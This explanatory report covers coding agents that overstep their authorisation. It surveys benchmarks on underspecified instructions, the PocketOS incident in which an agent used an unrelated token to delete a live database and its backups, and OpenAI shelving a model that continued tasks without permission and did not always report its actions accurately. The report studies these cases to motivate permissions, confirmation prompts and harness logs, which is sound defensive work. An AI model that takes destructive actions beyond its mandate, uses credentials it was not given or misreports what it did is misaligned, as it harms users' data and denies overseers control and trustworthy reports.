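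Asking often and asking when necessary are separate skills. An agent trained to ask useful questions with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions in response to 85.6% of incomplete instructions, and it correctly judged whether an instruction needed a question 83.95% of the time. Agents using other methods asked about as often but differed substantially in how well they judged when a question was needed. An agent also has to ask the right question and use the answer, which *Ambig-SWE* treats as two further skills. In *Ask or Assume* (2026), a group of coding agents asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and closed the performance gap with agents that had full instructions.

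The causes found in cars can also occur in software agents, where a single failure often involves two of them. For example, a user leaves out the target, and training has not taught the model to notice the omission.

### What UnderspecBench leaves out

Ji and colleagues ran light tools such as git, which tracks changes to code, but simulated the services that were too heavy to run for each test. The agents also had no one to stop a bad command, and no coworkers or company documents that might have shown which object the user meant. Each task has only one correct action, so some defensible alternatives may count as mistakes. Ji and colleagues regard their rates as a stress test of unsupervised agents, not a forecast of how often real companies will have incidents.

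Two of the three models they tested are also small. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses and 20,160 runs. It took 48 tasks with full instructions and removed either the goal, the context or the constraints, or made them ambiguous.

An unclear goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many agents stopped to ask for the missing information. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed all the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The agents mostly finished the work but broke rules that the request had stated unclearly or left out. Agents have little reason to ask about rules they don't know exist, and Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them finish much of the unfinished work but would not prevent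 most of the violations.

### Misunderstanding a boundary and disregarding one

An agent that breaks an unstated rule acts in an unintended way, but it isn't disobeying. It has misunderstood a boundary if it would have stayed inside had the user stated the boundary clearly. If the user did state it clearly and the agent crossed it anyway, the agent disregarded it. Clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding, but fixing disregard requires different training, or permissions that block the action.

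In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, looks disposable but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted it.

Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code took no unauthorised actions in the paired scenarios when the passage was included, compared with a rate of 17.1% when it was left out. The reported statistics imply about 76 pairs, so the true rate with the passage could still be as high as 4%. Even so, most of these failures look like misunderstandings of what the agent was permitted to do.

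That result is reassuring only for the few users who spell out the limits. Qu and colleagues also warn that stating the scope changes what a test measures, because the agent can match its actions to the text instead of working out the boundary.

The rate of unauthorised actions also varied with the harness. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% and was lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. It generates scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

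Training could produce either fault. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding models for completing tasks favours action over restraint. If finishing the task and respecting the user's limits nearly always coincide in training, a model may learn only to finish the task, which would be goal misgeneralisation.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026 (the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of what the agent did.

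Cursor, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and erased live customer data along with the volume's backups.

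The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental firms had no records. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the lost data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

When Crane later asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected, which would be a misunderstanding. It also admitted to breaking a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested, which would be disregard. But the agent wrote this explanation after the event, so it may not describe what actually caused the deletion. The rule it quoted also refers to git commands, so its wording didn't cover deleting a Railway volume, although its purpose obviously did. Crane does not quote his original request, so outsiders can't tell whether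 he had told the agent to stay in staging.

Regardless of what the agent understood, it needed a token with permission to delete the volume. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could delete data. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. None of the tokens he lists for a customer's own use seems to be limited to a single operation, such as changing domains, so Crane may be right that this wasn't possible.

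Railway also gave users who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but it offered no such period when a program sent the same command directly. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains this difference to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on April 13. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour period to deletions sent by programs.

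### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe.

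The same model had become better at completing difficult tasks. OpenAI calls the opposite fault "model laziness", where a model stops before the work is done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it push through obstacles. This is hard because a rejected password, for example, could be a glitch to work around or a sign that the agent shouldn't go further. An agent that always gives up is of little use, but one that always looks for another way in may use a token meant for something else. Both aims are sound, as with a Waymo car stopped near a school bus, and the designers have to decide which takes priority.

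Neither article reports how often this behaviour occurred or how clearly the testers had stated the limits, so it is unclear how much of it was misunderstanding and how much was disregard. But the case is evidence against the hope that greater capability alone will keep models within their scope.

### Permissions, questions and logs

The easiest precaution is for users to name the exact object, place and action. Like an operational design domain (ODD), a precise request leaves less for the agent to infer. But this isn't enough. In UnderspecBench, nearly a third of the actions overstepped even when the target was exact, although the intent was still vague in many of those runs.

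Permissions don't depend on the agent's understanding, just as a car kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. They can also be much finer than a road restriction, such as letting an agent read a database but not delete it. A blog post that shares Ji and colleagues' title, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), says that by default Codex can change files only in its working folder, has no network access, and must ask before it goes beyond either limit. The PocketOS case shows that such limits also have to cover any tokens the agent can find.

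Asking before an irreversible step is usually safer for a software agent than for a car. A car that stops to wait for advice may block an ambulance, but deleting a branch an hour later usually does no harm. *AgentAbstain* also gives an agent credit for completing the safe parts of a task while declining the dangerous part. Stopping partway can still cause damage, for example when a half-finished data transfer leaves both the old and the new system unusable.

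However, people may not pay much attention to these requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which Ji and colleagues cite as a sign of pressure to remove the prompts. The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful commands. A careful user who rejects those 10 and 60 unnecessary ones approves 93%. A user who approves 93% at random also lets through about nine of the ten harmful commands. To tell these users apart, a company would have to measure how many harmful commands they reject, perhaps by inserting harmless imitations.

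People would probably pay more attention to prompts if there were fewer of them. If only 20 of 1,000 commands are irreversible, asking about those alone removes 98% of the interruptions. The harness would have to detect which commands are irreversible, which is difficult for the same reason that a car's runtime monitor has difficulty detecting danger: the dangerous case may look ordinary. The command that deleted PocketOS's data was a short web request. The service that receives the command is better placed to assess it, and Crane wants such services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Delaying irreversible commands by 48 hours would be less disruptive, because they could be cancelled during that time and nobody would be interrupted.

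Logs can be more complete for software than for cars. A car that fails to detect a bus's flashing lights has no record of them, but a harness can record every command it runs. Recording only the commands typed into the shell, the computer's text interface, is not enough, because a harness's built-in tools for reading and editing files bypass it. Qu and colleagues also logged those tools and compared the files before and after each run. Without the tool logs, they could have missed an agent that opened a password file and changed nothing. The record should come from the harness rather than the agent's own summary, since GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report its actions accurately.
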